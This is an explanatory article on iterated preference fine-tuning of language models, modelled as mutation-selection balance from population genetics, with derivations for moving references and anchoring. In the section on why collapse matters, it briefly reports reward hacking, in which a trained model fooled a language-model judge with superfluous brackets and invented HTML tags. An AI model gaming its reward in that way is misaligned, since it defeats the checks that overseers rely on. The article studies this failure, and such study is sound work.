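# Iterated fine-tuning as a balance between selection and mutation

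## What are iterated fine-tuning and mutation-selection balance?

Iterated fine-tuning means training a language model in rounds, each starting from the model the last one produced. In the kind discussed here, each round somewhat raises the probability of responses that people, or an automatic judge standing in for them, prefer. Mutation-selection balance is an idea from population genetics, about a century old. Natural selection removes harmful gene variants while mutation keeps making new ones, and the frequency of these variants settles where the losses and gains cancel.

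Iterated fine-tuning and mutation-selection balance share some algebra. An ideal round of preference training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and a generation of selection multiplies the frequency of each variant by its fitness. Developers also often pull a model back toward its earlier version. This restores probability to responses that training had made rare, and it looks much like mutation. If the similarity holds, geneticists may already know when repeated training leaves a model with a range of responses and when it concentrates nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring ones.

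### One round of preference training

A language model writes its answer piece by piece with some randomness, so it gives many different answers to the same prompt over many runs. For a fixed prompt, one can treat the model as a list of probabilities, one for each complete response, that add up to one. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with one prompt and K candidate responses. This is a drastic simplification, since a real model answers every prompt with the same weights, and a change meant for one prompt also affects others. The *initial model*, written p0, is the model before the first round of preference training. Usually it has already learned from a large body of text and then from good example answers.

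Preference training needs a *reward*, a number r for each response. For a maths problem a program can check the answer and award a 1 or a 0. For most other requests people have to judge, and since people compare two answers more easily than they score one, developers collect pairs of responses and ask which is better. The usual way to get from pairs to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer the first response to the second is

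1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance when the gap is 1 and an 88% chance when the gap is 2. Developers fit a *reward model*, normally another language model that outputs a single number, to the recorded choices.

The classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then adjusts the language model to earn a high average reward without straying too far from a *reference*, a model that the training penalizes departures from. The quantity to maximize is

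average reward − β × KL(p ‖ ref),

where p is the model in training and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/ref) over the responses that p produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the price of disagreement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the fact that this problem has an exact solution:

p(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

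with Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason takes only a line. Call the right-hand side p\*. The quantity to maximize then equals β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*); the first term does not depend on p, and the second is at its best, zero, only when p equals p\*.

The *selection strength*, b, is 1/β. An ideal round multiplies each response's probability by w = exp(b r), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. For example, if a model gives three responses with probabilities 70%, 25% and 5%, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and b is 1, then the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. After rescaling, the probabilities are 40%, 39% and 21%, so the best response is about four times as likely as it was before the round.

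The KL penalty protects variety only weakly. As *ARMOR* (2026) points out, it penalizes the model for producing responses that the reference would rarely produce, but not for dropping valid responses that the reference gives. If a model stopped giving responses that made up a tenth of the reference's output, and kept the rest in proportion, its penalty would be only β log(1/0.9), or about 0.1β.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same p\* without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r = β log(p/ref) + β log Z. When this goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, log Z cancels, because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. What remains is a loss that depends only on the model, the reference and the recorded choices:

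−log σ( β log(p(chosen)/ref(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected)/ref(rejected)) ),

where σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training lowers this loss by raising the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, relative to the reference. If people's choices do follow Bradley-Terry, and if the data and the optimizer are good enough, a round of DPO is therefore the same multiplication by exp(b r).

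The simplest of the three methods is to sample several responses, keep the good ones, and fine-tune the model to imitate them. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a step of this kind, called rejection sampling, between two stages of reinforcement learning. This method also favours high reward, but by a different rule. If one draws two responses from the three-response model above and keeps the better, the probabilities become 49%, 41% and 10%, so the multipliers are 0.70, 1.65 and 1.95. These depend on how the responses rank and how common each one is, not on the size of the reward gaps. If the best response already had half the probability, its multiplier would be only 1.5.

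### Fixed and moving references

Everything so far concerns one round. Over several rounds, the choice of reference model matters a great deal. A *fixed* reference remains the initial model throughout, as in ordinary DPO and classic RLHF. Developers replace a *moving* reference from time to time with a recent version of the model in training.

Moving references are common. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) proposed trust-region DPO, which has two kinds of update. A "soft" update blends the current model's weights into the reference at every step, while a "hard" update replaces the reference with the current model after a set number of steps. Standard iterative DPO uses the model from each round as the reference for the next, as *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, *DeepSeekMath* (2024)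 describes an iterative version that sets the reference to the current model in every iteration and continues to train the reward model on fresh samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, took a new reference every 400 steps over 10,400 steps, for 26 references in total. NVIDIA's prolonged training runs, known as ProRL, reset the reference at irregular intervals, mainly when validation scores fell or stopped improving (*Scaling Up RL*, 2025).

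Gorbatovski and colleagues reset the reference to reduce overoptimization, the decline in quality that sets in as a model moves far from its reference. NVIDIA's team did so because the KL term came to dominate the objective as training went on, which shrank the updates, and a reset let the model change more freely again. Resets can work well, at least over a few rounds. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts. Its summaries beat the comparison summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a fixed reference. Fu and Xue ran iterative DPO with some deliberately mislabelled preferences, and performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. Neither experiment ran long enough to establish where such training ends up, but the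 next section shows mathematically where it ends up when the rounds are ideal.

A moving reference only limits how far the model can travel in one round. This is also true of the soft update, where the reference trails behind the model and nothing pulls either of them back to p0. *Anchoring* here means any step that pulls the trained model back toward the initial model in every round. The *anchor weight* u, between 0 and 1, is the initial model's share of the mixture. One can mix the two models by averaging either their probabilities or their log probabilities, and the choice matters. Some recent recipes drop the KL penalty altogether, and Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

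### Selection, mutation and drift

An *allele* is one version of a gene. The simplest theory deals with *haploid* organisms such as bacteria, which carry a single set of genes and reproduce by copying themselves, so an individual's type is just the allele it carries. *Fitness* is the relative number of offspring that a type leaves. If a type makes up a share x of the population and has fitness w, its share in the next generation is x times w, divided by the population's mean fitness. This change in shares is *selection*, and the calculation is the same as before. Three alleles at 70%, 25% and 5%, with fitnesses of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, would again become 40%, 39% and 21% after one generation. Only relative fitness matters, since doubling every w leaves the shares unchanged. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the trained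 model.

*Mutation* is a copying error that turns one type into another. In 1928, J. B. S. Haldane formulated the equation that combines mutation with selection, and *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* derives it for haploid populations. For example, suppose a normal allele has fitness 1 and a harmful one has fitness 1 − s, with s = 0.1, so that carriers leave a tenth fewer offspring. In each generation, a fraction u = 0.001 of normal copies mutate into the harmful form, and none mutate back.

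Suppose that 5% of a population of a million carry the harmful allele. Selection takes away about 4,800 carriers in a generation and mutation adds about 950, so the number falls. At 1% selection takes away 991 and mutation adds 991, and there the frequency stays. If the population starts with no carriers at all, it climbs to the same 1%. In general the harmful allele settles at

u/s,

the rate of supply over the strength of removal. For this model the formula is exact as long as u is smaller than s. *Natural selection. III* (2011) notes that it also holds, at least approximately, for organisms with two sets of genes if one copy of the allele is enough to do harm. When it takes two copies, the harmful allele can hide from selection in carriers of one, and the frequency rises to the square root of u/s, which here would be 10%.

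In the same example, mean fitness at the balance is 1 − s × (u/s), or 1 − u, so mutation lowers it by a thousandth however harmful the allele is. Geneticists call this reduction the *load*. If u is larger than s, the balance at u/s no longer exists (it would lie above 100%), and the normal allele dies out although it is the fitter one. This is the simplest case of an *error threshold*, a mutation rate above which selection can no longer keep the fittest type common. Hermisson, Redner and colleagues (2002), in *Mutation—Selection Balance*, stress that only some models have a threshold and that even defining one requires care. They state that an infinite haploid population approaches a single stable equilibrium, in which every type survives at some positive frequency, if mutation can lead from any type to any other through some chain of steps.

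Real populations are not infinite, so chance affects who reproduces. In the Wright-Fisher model, the standard description, each member of the new generation has a parent drawn at random from the old one. Selection biases that draw, as *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) explains. An allele with no advantage or disadvantage keeps the same frequency on average, but in any one population its frequency changes at random, a process called *genetic drift*. In a population of 100, such an allele with a single carrier has a 37% chance of leaving no copy in the next generation. Without mutation the loss is permanent, and eventually one allele takes over the whole population, which geneticists call *fixation*.

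### The proposed dictionary

The table matches terms from iterated fine-tuning with terms from mutation-selection balance. Each match is a claim that could be wrong, and the last column gives the condition it depends on.

| Preference training | Population genetics | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A complete response to one prompt | A type | Training on one response leaves the odds among the others alone |
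| exp(b r) | Fitness | The multiplier belongs to the response and stays the same from round to round |
| A round | A generation | Each round comes close to its ideal solution before the next begins |
| The initial model p0 | The source of mutants | Anchoring adds probability in the way that mutation adds individuals |
| The responses sampled in a round | A finite population | What the model learns in a round depends on that sample alone |

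The fitness entry is already inexact. As the example above showed, keeping the better of two samples does not weight responses by exp(b r) for any constant b. In DeepSeekMath's iterative scheme, the reward model changes between iterations, which in biology would correspond to a changing environment. People's choices also don't always follow the Bradley-Terry model, and when they don't, a response's advantage can depend on which responses it competes against.

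The entry for mutants needs a different caveat. A mutant in nature resembles its parent, whereas an anchor brings back the same mixture of responses in the same proportions, no matter which responses the current model tends to produce. That mixture also includes the best responses, so bringing it back is not purely harmful.

Suppose the reward gap between the best response and a worse one is 1, b is 1, and p0 seldom gives the best response. The worse response then has a relative fitness of exp(−1), or about 0.37, so s is about 0.63. If an anchor weight of 0.01 acts like a mutation rate, the worse response should settle near 0.01/0.63, or 1.6% of the probability. Selection here is much stronger than in the genetic example, and a weak anchor would leave little variety.

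### Why collapse matters

The *reward maximizers* are the responses with the highest reward in training. *Collapse* means that nearly all the probability moves onto them. Collapse would not be a problem if the reward measured exactly what people want, because the model would always give the best answer, and anyone who also wanted variety could include it in the reward.

The reward is nearly always a proxy. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, mostly between responses that the initial model was likely to give, and its scores are less reliable for responses far from those. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems, using as the reward the verdict of another small language model that could see the correct answers. The trained model solved 37.5% of the test problems before training, 1.9% after training without any penalty,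 and 55.5% after training with a KL penalty. In their experiments with such judges, they saw a model fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. This is *reward hacking*, and in such cases the responses that maximize the reward are ones nobody wants. DeepSeek's developers had a similar worry about DeepSeek-R1, so they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement stage.

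Correcting a mistaken reward may not bring lost responses back, because training can reinforce only what the model produces. In theory they can recover, since multiplying by exp(b r) never reduces a probability to zero. If b and the reward advantage both equal 1, a response that had fallen to one in a million would draw level with the rest in about 14 rounds. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, point out that with rewards of 0 and 1 the estimated training signal is zero unless the batch contains a correct response, and that a response with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to appear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero drew 16 responses to each question, so a correct answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in fewer than 2% of such groups.

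Huang and colleagues also describe a failure in the opposite direction, *coverage collapse*, in which the probability of the best responses falls close to zero during training even while the average reward rises. A lost response is hard to recover for the same reason as a lost allele. An allele that has vanished from a population returns only if mutation produces it again, and the closest equivalent to mutation for a response that a model has stopped giving is a pull toward a model that still gives it.

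## Why does training with a moving reference end on reward maximizers?

Each ideal round multiplies a response's probability by exp(b r) and renormalizes, and with a moving reference the next round starts from the result. The multipliers compound, so after enough rounds only the responses with the highest reward keep a noticeable share of the probability. Weaker selection, meaning a smaller b, leads to the same result but takes more rounds.

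### From one round to many

As the previous section showed, an ideal round ends at p\*, because the quantity it maximizes equals β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*). To get there from the average reward minus the KL penalty, one writes r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and moves it inside the logarithm:

β Σ p(y) log( ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / p(y) ).

Dividing the numerator by its total, Z, turns it into p\* and leaves a separate term, β log Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the same algebra to show that after an imperfect round, a model p falls short of the best possible value by exactly β KL(p ‖ p\*). The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

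The solution depends only on the reference and the rewards. If the reference is fixed, a second ideal round therefore returns the same p\* as the first, and training has nowhere further to go. If the reference moves, the second round starts from p1, the third from p2, and so on (∝ means "equal once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one"):

p1 ∝ p0 exp(b r)

p2 ∝ p1 exp(b r) ∝ p0 exp(2 b r)

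p_t ∝ p0 exp(t b r)

In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this formula and point out that t rounds are equivalent to one round against the initial model with β divided by t. If each of the 26 stages of DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reached its ideal solution, the whole run would have had a KL penalty 26 times weaker than the one its developers set. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same build-up in diffusion models, which many image generators use. When the rewards change between rounds, the exponents still add, and the response with the highest total reward comes to dominate.

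The limit follows from the formula. Call the highest reward r\*. After t rounds, and before rescaling, each response has the weight

p0(y) × exp(−t b (r\* − r(y))).

This weight shrinks towards zero for any response whose reward is below r\*, but stays at p0(y) when the reward equals r\*, because the exponent is then zero. So training converges to the initial model restricted to the reward maximizers, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

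Suppose the initial model gives two equally good answers 6% and 2% of the time, and worse answers otherwise. In the limit, the worse answers disappear and the two good ones have probabilities of 75% and 25%, because every round preserves their three-to-one ratio. When a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every correct answer is a maximizer, so the limit keeps all of the initial model's correct answers in their original proportions. In this theory, then, collapse need not mean a single response, although real rounds use finite samples and can lose tied responses by chance.

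### The same equation in biology

An ideal round and a generation of selection follow the same rule, the discrete-time replicator equation, which *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) sets out. The equation describes a population that is haploid, because each response is passed on whole, with no mixing of parents. The population is also infinite, because the multipliers apply exactly, with no random sampling, and it has no mutation, because a moving reference never brings anything back from p0.

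Sharing an equation is weaker evidence that two processes are alike than it seems. Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), showed that Bayes's rule has this form too. The initial model would be the prior belief, and exp(b r) the likelihood of the evidence. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) cautions that many systems grow in proportion and renormalize without being instances of Bayesian inference, and that the match with Bayes's rule fails once mutation is included. Likewise, theorems about the equation apply to ideal training, but this doesn't justify applying facts about organisms to it.

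### How long it takes

Log-odds are the easiest scale on which to follow the process; *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) calls them its natural coordinates. For two responses A and C,

log(p_t(A)/p_t(C)) = log(p0(A)/p0(C)) + t b (r(A) − r(C)),

which is a straight line in t.

If the best response starts with a probability of one in a million and every other response has a reward lower by 1, its log-odds against the rest start at −13.8 and rise by b each round. Its probability reaches one half when the log-odds reach zero, which takes about 138 rounds at b = 0.1, compared with the 14 mentioned earlier for b = 1.

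The probability itself follows an S-shaped curve. At b = 0.1, the response needs about 92 rounds to go from one in a million to 1%, then 46 more to reach 50% and another 46 to reach 99%. For most of the first hundred rounds, someone reading samples from the model would probably never see the response that later takes over. A response that started a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, would reach each of these levels only 69 rounds later.

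Shu and colleagues give a version of this curve as a guarantee. If every response in some useful set scores higher than every response outside it by at least some gap, the set's probability rises at least as fast as the curve for that gap. The guarantee is empty if the set starts with a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero. A language model assigns some positive probability to nearly any string of text, so the formal limit includes strings that no one would ever see the model write, such as nonsense that a faulty reward model happens to score highly. At b = 1 and with a reward advantage of 1, a string with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would take over in about 230 rounds. This holds only for an infinite population, because an actual run would never sample such a string and so could not reward it.

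Training is also slow to separate responses with nearly equal rewards. If two responses start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.01, the better one needs about 460 rounds at b = 1 to become 99 times as probable as the other, and about 4,600 at b = 0.1. A model can therefore quickly lose its bad responses but keep giving a range of nearly optimal ones for as long as anyone is likely to train it.

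### Why progress slows

Write W for the mean fitness before a round, the average of w = exp(b r). The round multiplies each probability by w/W, so the mean fitness afterwards is the average of w² divided by W. Subtracting W leaves the gain:

gain in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness.

This is the simplest case of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from genetics. Shu and colleagues show the related result that the mean of the reward itself rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, if one measures time as t times b.

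The three responses from the previous section, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and b = 1, show how this works over several rounds.

| Rounds completed | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean fitness | Gain in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 3.02 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 4.91 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 6.31 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8% | 91% | 6.97 | 0.26 |
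| 5 | 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 7.23 | 0.10 |

The middle response gains probability while its fitness is above average and loses probability once the average exceeds it. The gain in average fitness peaks in the second round and then shrinks, because selection reduces the variance in fitness that drives it. When that variance reaches zero, further rounds change nothing. Many different responses may still have nonzero probability at that point, but they all have the same fitness.

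The formula also means that a developer who sees a flat reward curve cannot tell from the average alone whether training has run out of variance or whether something better is still too rare to raise the average noticeably. In the one-in-a-million example at b = 1, with the ordinary responses' fitness set to 1, the first round raises mean fitness by only about three millionths, so average reward would look as flat then as it does after the takeover.

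### Retraining on the images people pick

The theory does not require anyone to set out to maximize a reward. Some image generators show several versions of a picture and let the user pick one, and the picked images can end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this loop. In their model, each round draws K images from the current generator, and a user picks image k with probability

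exp(r_k) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K)),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to K options. The next generator learns to imitate the picked images. It never sees a reward or a rejected image.

As K grows, the multiplier for an image approaches exp(r) divided by its average, which is the multiplier of an ideal round with b = 1. In that limit, t rounds of picking and imitating give the same model as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. For a finite K, the multiplier depends on the competing images and is at most K. With four images to choose from, as Midjourney offers, an image with a probability of one in a million needs at least ten rounds to reach a probability of one half, however much people like it.

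The destination is the same for any K of two or more. The multiplier is larger for higher rewards and identical for equal ones, and the proof needs little else. Ferbach and colleagues first show that the mean of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) / exp(r\*),

a weaker cousin of Fisher's theorem with the maximum fitness in the denominator. It follows that the mean converges to its maximum and the variance to zero. Images with equal rewards always receive equal multipliers, so proportions among the maximizers never change, and the only thing left to show is that their combined probability goes to one. The limit is again the initial model restricted to the reward maximizers. The theorem assumes that the initial model gives these a positive probability in total, which is a real restriction for images, where a single exact maximum may have none.

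The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a generator trained on its 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, simulated choices kept 2,500 of them, and the generator was retrained on those. The reward was five times the probability that an image classifier, correct on 92.39% of test images, gave to the class "airplane". Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the output collapsed to airplanes. A second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward didn't specify a class, yet the class proportions grew increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three separate runs gave similar curves.

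They also ran a smaller test with points in eight clusters. The reward was constant within a distance of 1 from the centre of one cluster and fell with distance beyond that. They included the flat region so that many points would tie for the highest reward and the process would not shrink to a single point. After five rounds, the points had gathered in the favoured cluster.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment for 25 rounds and measured the resulting variety. With a single target class, the entropy of the class proportions ended at 0.032, against 2.303 for an even spread, which means that at least 99% of the images belonged to one class. Variance within classes was also low, at 0.05 compared with 0.72 when the target alternated between two classes. Selection alone may not explain this low variance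 within classes. Under Ferbach and colleagues' scaling, an airplane that the classifier rates at 0.99 becomes only 3.5 times rarer over 25 rounds relative to one rated at 1.00, so much of the variety among convincing airplanes should survive. Retraining on just 2,500 images a round could account for part of the loss.

In a toy version of the loop, Falahati and colleagues varied K, the number of options per choice, from 16 to 1,024. The curves were nearly the same for K of 256 and above, but reward rose and diversity fell more slowly at 16 and 32. The formula with exp(r) therefore overstates the speed of these changes when people choose among only a few options. They also ran 30 rounds on a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, each time selecting from 500 continuations and fine-tuning on the selected ones. Selecting for helpfulness alone or safety alone left 47 to 49% of word pairs distinct,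 compared with about 60% when the two rewards alternated. Variety fell as the theory predicts, but the model was far from full collapse. Fine-tuning in practice also differs from the idealized rounds in the theory.

### Noisy and differing raters

Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward function. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add a random term ε to each candidate's reward, to represent both inconsistent raters and raters with different tastes. When the pool of candidates is very large, a response's fitness is then

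Q = exp(r) × average of exp(ε).

Without anchoring, the loop converges to the initial model restricted to the responses with the highest Q, and the gain per round is again the variance of Q divided by its mean. The same limit has been proved for a finite pool, assuming the noise ε has the same distribution for every response. Q is then proportional to exp(r), so the noise does not affect which responses remain.

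If the noise differs between responses, it can determine which one takes over, because averaging after the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards. Suppose all raters give one response a reward of 1, so its Q is 2.72. Half of them give a second response a reward of 2, and the other half give it −1. The second response's average reward is only 0.5, but its Q is (7.39 + 0.37)/2, or 3.88, so it takes over.

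This result depends on Zhao and colleagues' choice to draw ε independently for each candidate, as if a different person scored each one. If a single person compares all the candidates in a set, disagreement no longer averages out, and Falahati and colleagues prove that when two groups have different favourites, both favourites can survive.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the limit is sensitive to small changes in the rewards. If some responses fall just short of the highest Q, a change large enough to close that gap can move the limit to a distribution that has no responses in common with the old one. A small change can also break a tie. In the earlier example, with tied answers at 6% and 2%, an extra 0.001 of reward for the rarer answer would eventually give it all the probability. They therefore argue for mixing reference data into every round.

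The fragility matters more the longer training lasts. At b = 1, the rarer answer would need about 1,100 rounds to become as likely as the more common one. If no reward is off by more than η, the errors can shift the log-odds between two responses by at most 2 t b η over t rounds. With b = 1 and 30 rounds, an error of 0.001 can shift the log-odds by at most 0.06, which hardly changes the model. An error of 0.1 could shift them by 6, enough to turn even odds into about 400 to 1.

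Exact ties in reward are common when a program marks answers right or wrong, but rare when a reward model outputs a score with many decimal places. With such scores, training usually converges to a single response for each prompt, but responses that score almost as high can keep substantial probability for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

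## Does anchoring to the initial model act like mutation?

Anchoring acts like mutation when each round averages the initial model's probabilities into the result, but not when it averages log-probabilities. In the first case, the model follows the same equation as a population under selection and a simple kind of mutation. In the second, which includes a KL penalty toward a mixed reference, training settles on a different distribution, and the anchor weight behaves more like the inverse of a population size than like a mutation rate.

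### Averaging probabilities

Linear mixing selects first and then blends in the initial model:

p_next(y) = u p0(y) + (1 − u) p(y) w(y) / W,

where W is again the mean fitness. Zhao and colleagues get this rule by mixing training data. In each round of their loop, a share u of the examples comes from a fixed source and the rest are outputs that people picked. The model that makes such a dataset most likely is the mixture itself, so an anchor weight of 0.05 means that one training example in twenty comes from the fixed source. That source can be the initial model or a good estimate of real data.

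For the comparison with mutation, let m(x → y) be the probability that a parent of type x has offspring of type y. Selection followed by mutation gives

p_next(y) = Σ m(x → y) p(x) w(x) / W,

with the sum over all parent types x. Suppose that each offspring copies its parent with probability 1 − u and otherwise takes a type drawn at random from p0. The sum then reduces to linear mixing, exactly and for any number of types. Geneticists call this parent-independent mutation. The harmful allele described earlier, which settled at u/s, is the special case in which p0 consists entirely of the harmful form.

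Immigration leads to the same equation. If a share u of an island's population arrives each generation from a large mainland whose composition never changes, the island follows linear mixing with the mainland as p0. Immigration describes Zhao and colleagues' loop more literally than mutation does, because the examples from the fixed source are not altered copies of anything the current model wrote. The frequencies are the same under both processes, so theorems about either one apply.

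Under linear mixing, no response ends a round with a probability below u p0(y). An answer that the initial model gave 10% of the time therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.5% at u = 0.05, however low its reward. If developers then correct the reward, so that this answer beats all others by 1 at b = 1, its probability passes one half in the sixth round. Without an anchor, an answer needs one round of favourable reward for each equally unfavourable round to return to its initial probability.

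### Averaging log-probabilities

Geometric mixing first builds a reference from the current model and the initial one,

ref_t(y) ∝ p_t(y)^(1 − u) × p0(y)^u,

and then runs an ordinary KL-penalized round against it, which multiplies by exp(b r):

p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y)^(1 − u) × p0(y)^u × exp(b r(y)).

Chen and colleagues use this reference in their model of repeated preference training, where α is 1 − u. They say it describes moving references like those in trust-region DPO, although the soft update in trust-region DPO has no lasting pull toward p0.

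A developer can get the same result with two separate penalties,

(1 − u) β KL(p ‖ p_t) + u β KL(p ‖ p0),

because this differs from β KL(p ‖ ref_t) only by an amount that does not depend on p. The anchor weight is thus the share of the penalty that refers to the initial model.

Log-odds again make the process easy to follow. Let D_t be the amount by which the log-odds between two responses have moved from their initial value after t rounds, and let Δ be the difference in reward. Then

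D_{t+1} = (1 − u) D_t + b Δ.

Each round adds bΔ, as it does without an anchor, but also removes a share u of the total so far. The total stops growing when the loss, u D, equals the gain, bΔ, which happens at D = bΔ/u. Applied to every pair of responses, this gives the equilibrium

p(y) ∝ p0(y) × exp(b r(y) / u).

A single round against the initial model would give the same answer if the penalty were weakened from β to uβ. This is because, in the version with two penalties, p and p_t are the same once the model stops changing, so the penalty toward p_t no longer has any effect and only uβ KL(p ‖ p0) remains.

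The equilibrium is the model that 1/u ideal rounds with a moving reference would produce, or 20 rounds if u = 0.05. Anchored training approaches it more slowly, with 20 rounds covering 64% of the distance on the log-odds scale and 100 rounds covering more than 99%. If the rewards never change, one round with a weaker penalty could therefore achieve the same result as many anchored rounds. Any benefit from the extra rounds has to come from things the idealized theory leaves out, such as fresh samples or a retrained reward model.

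Geometric anchoring does help when some rounds use bad rewards. The effect of a single mistaken round shrinks by a factor of 1 − u in every later round, so at u = 0.05 it halves about every 14 rounds. With a moving reference and no anchor, the effect never fades. Fu and Xue describe how the bias from noisy preferences passes through the reference into each new objective. An anchor also reduces the harm from errors that persist. If every reward is within η of its correct value, the errors can shift the log-odds between two responses by at most 2bη/u, no matter how long training lasts. With b = 0.1, u = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the odds change by a factor of at most 1.5.

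### A rare best response under both rules

In the previous section's example, the best response starts with a probability of one in a million, b = 0.1, and every other reward is lower by 1. Without an anchor, its probability reaches one half after about 138 rounds. With geometric mixing at u = 0.05, its odds rise only by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05), or 7.4, so its probability stays at about seven in a million however long training continues. Reaching one half would require b/u = 13.8, or an anchor weight u of about 0.007.

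| Anchor weight u | Odds multiplied by | Final share of the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.007 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.005 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving the anchor weight u from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the response's final share from 2% to nearly 100%. The final share is a smooth function of u, but it changes so fast, because u is in the denominator of an exponent, that an experimenter who tried only a few values might conclude there was a threshold. Where the steep part falls depends on the initial model. For a response that starts at one in a billion, u has to fall to about 0.005 before the final share reaches one half.

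Linear mixing with the same b and u = 0.05 takes the response to about 47%, as derived in the next section. While the response is rare, each round multiplies its probability by (1 − u) × exp(b), or 0.95 × 1.105, which is about 1.05, so it keeps growing. A response that started at one in a billion would also reach about 47%, only later. Under geometric mixing, the pull toward the initial model gets stronger the further the response moves from its initial log-odds, so a response that starts far behind may never catch up.

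When selection is strong, however, geometric mixing protects variety less than linear mixing does. With b = 1 and u = 0.01, linear mixing leaves a worse response at 1.6%, as estimated earlier. Geometric mixing divides that response's odds relative to the best response by exp(100). Even if the worse response began a million times as common as the best, its final share would be below 10⁻³⁷. The right anchor weight for one kind of recipe therefore can't be inferred from the weight used in the other.

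The two rules also differ in how much they restore a response that training has nearly or completely eliminated. Suppose the initial model gave a response 1% of the time, training has reduced it to one in a trillion, and the next round applies the anchor with no selection. At u = 0.05, linear mixing brings the response back to 0.05%, while geometric mixing raises it to about three in a trillion. If the probability had reached exactly zero, geometric mixing would leave it there, because zero to the power 1 − u is still zero. Mutation can bring back an allele that has disappeared, which is the main reason not to call geometric mixing mutation.

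### The closest counterpart in genetics

The formula p0 exp(b r/u) does occur in population genetics, in a theory where chance plays a large part. In *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Sella and Hirsh (2005) studied finite populations in which one genotype at a time is fixed, meaning every individual carries it. A genotype here is a complete version of the stretch of DNA in question. Occasionally a mutant appears, and its descendants either die out or replace everyone else. The population therefore moves from one genotype to another, and the theory gives the share of time it spends at each over a long period.

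Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, derive this distribution for a wide class of models. In a population of N individuals of type A, mutants of type B arise at a rate of N times the mutation rate from A to B. Each takes over with a probability φ that depends on the ratio of the two fitnesses, f_B/f_A. In the steady state, moves from A to B are as frequent as moves from B to A. The time at B relative to the time at A is therefore what mutation alone would produce, multiplied by

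φ(f_B/f_A) / φ(f_A/f_B).

In the Moran model, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, and this ratio is exactly (f_B/f_A)^(N − 1). Writing π0 for the distribution that mutation alone would produce, the result is

share of time at y ∝ π0(y) × f(y)^(N − 1).

This is the equilibrium of geometric mixing when f = exp(b r) and N − 1 = 1/u. An anchor weight of 0.05 corresponds to a population of 21. The rare response reaches one half at a weight of 0.007, which corresponds to a population of about 140.

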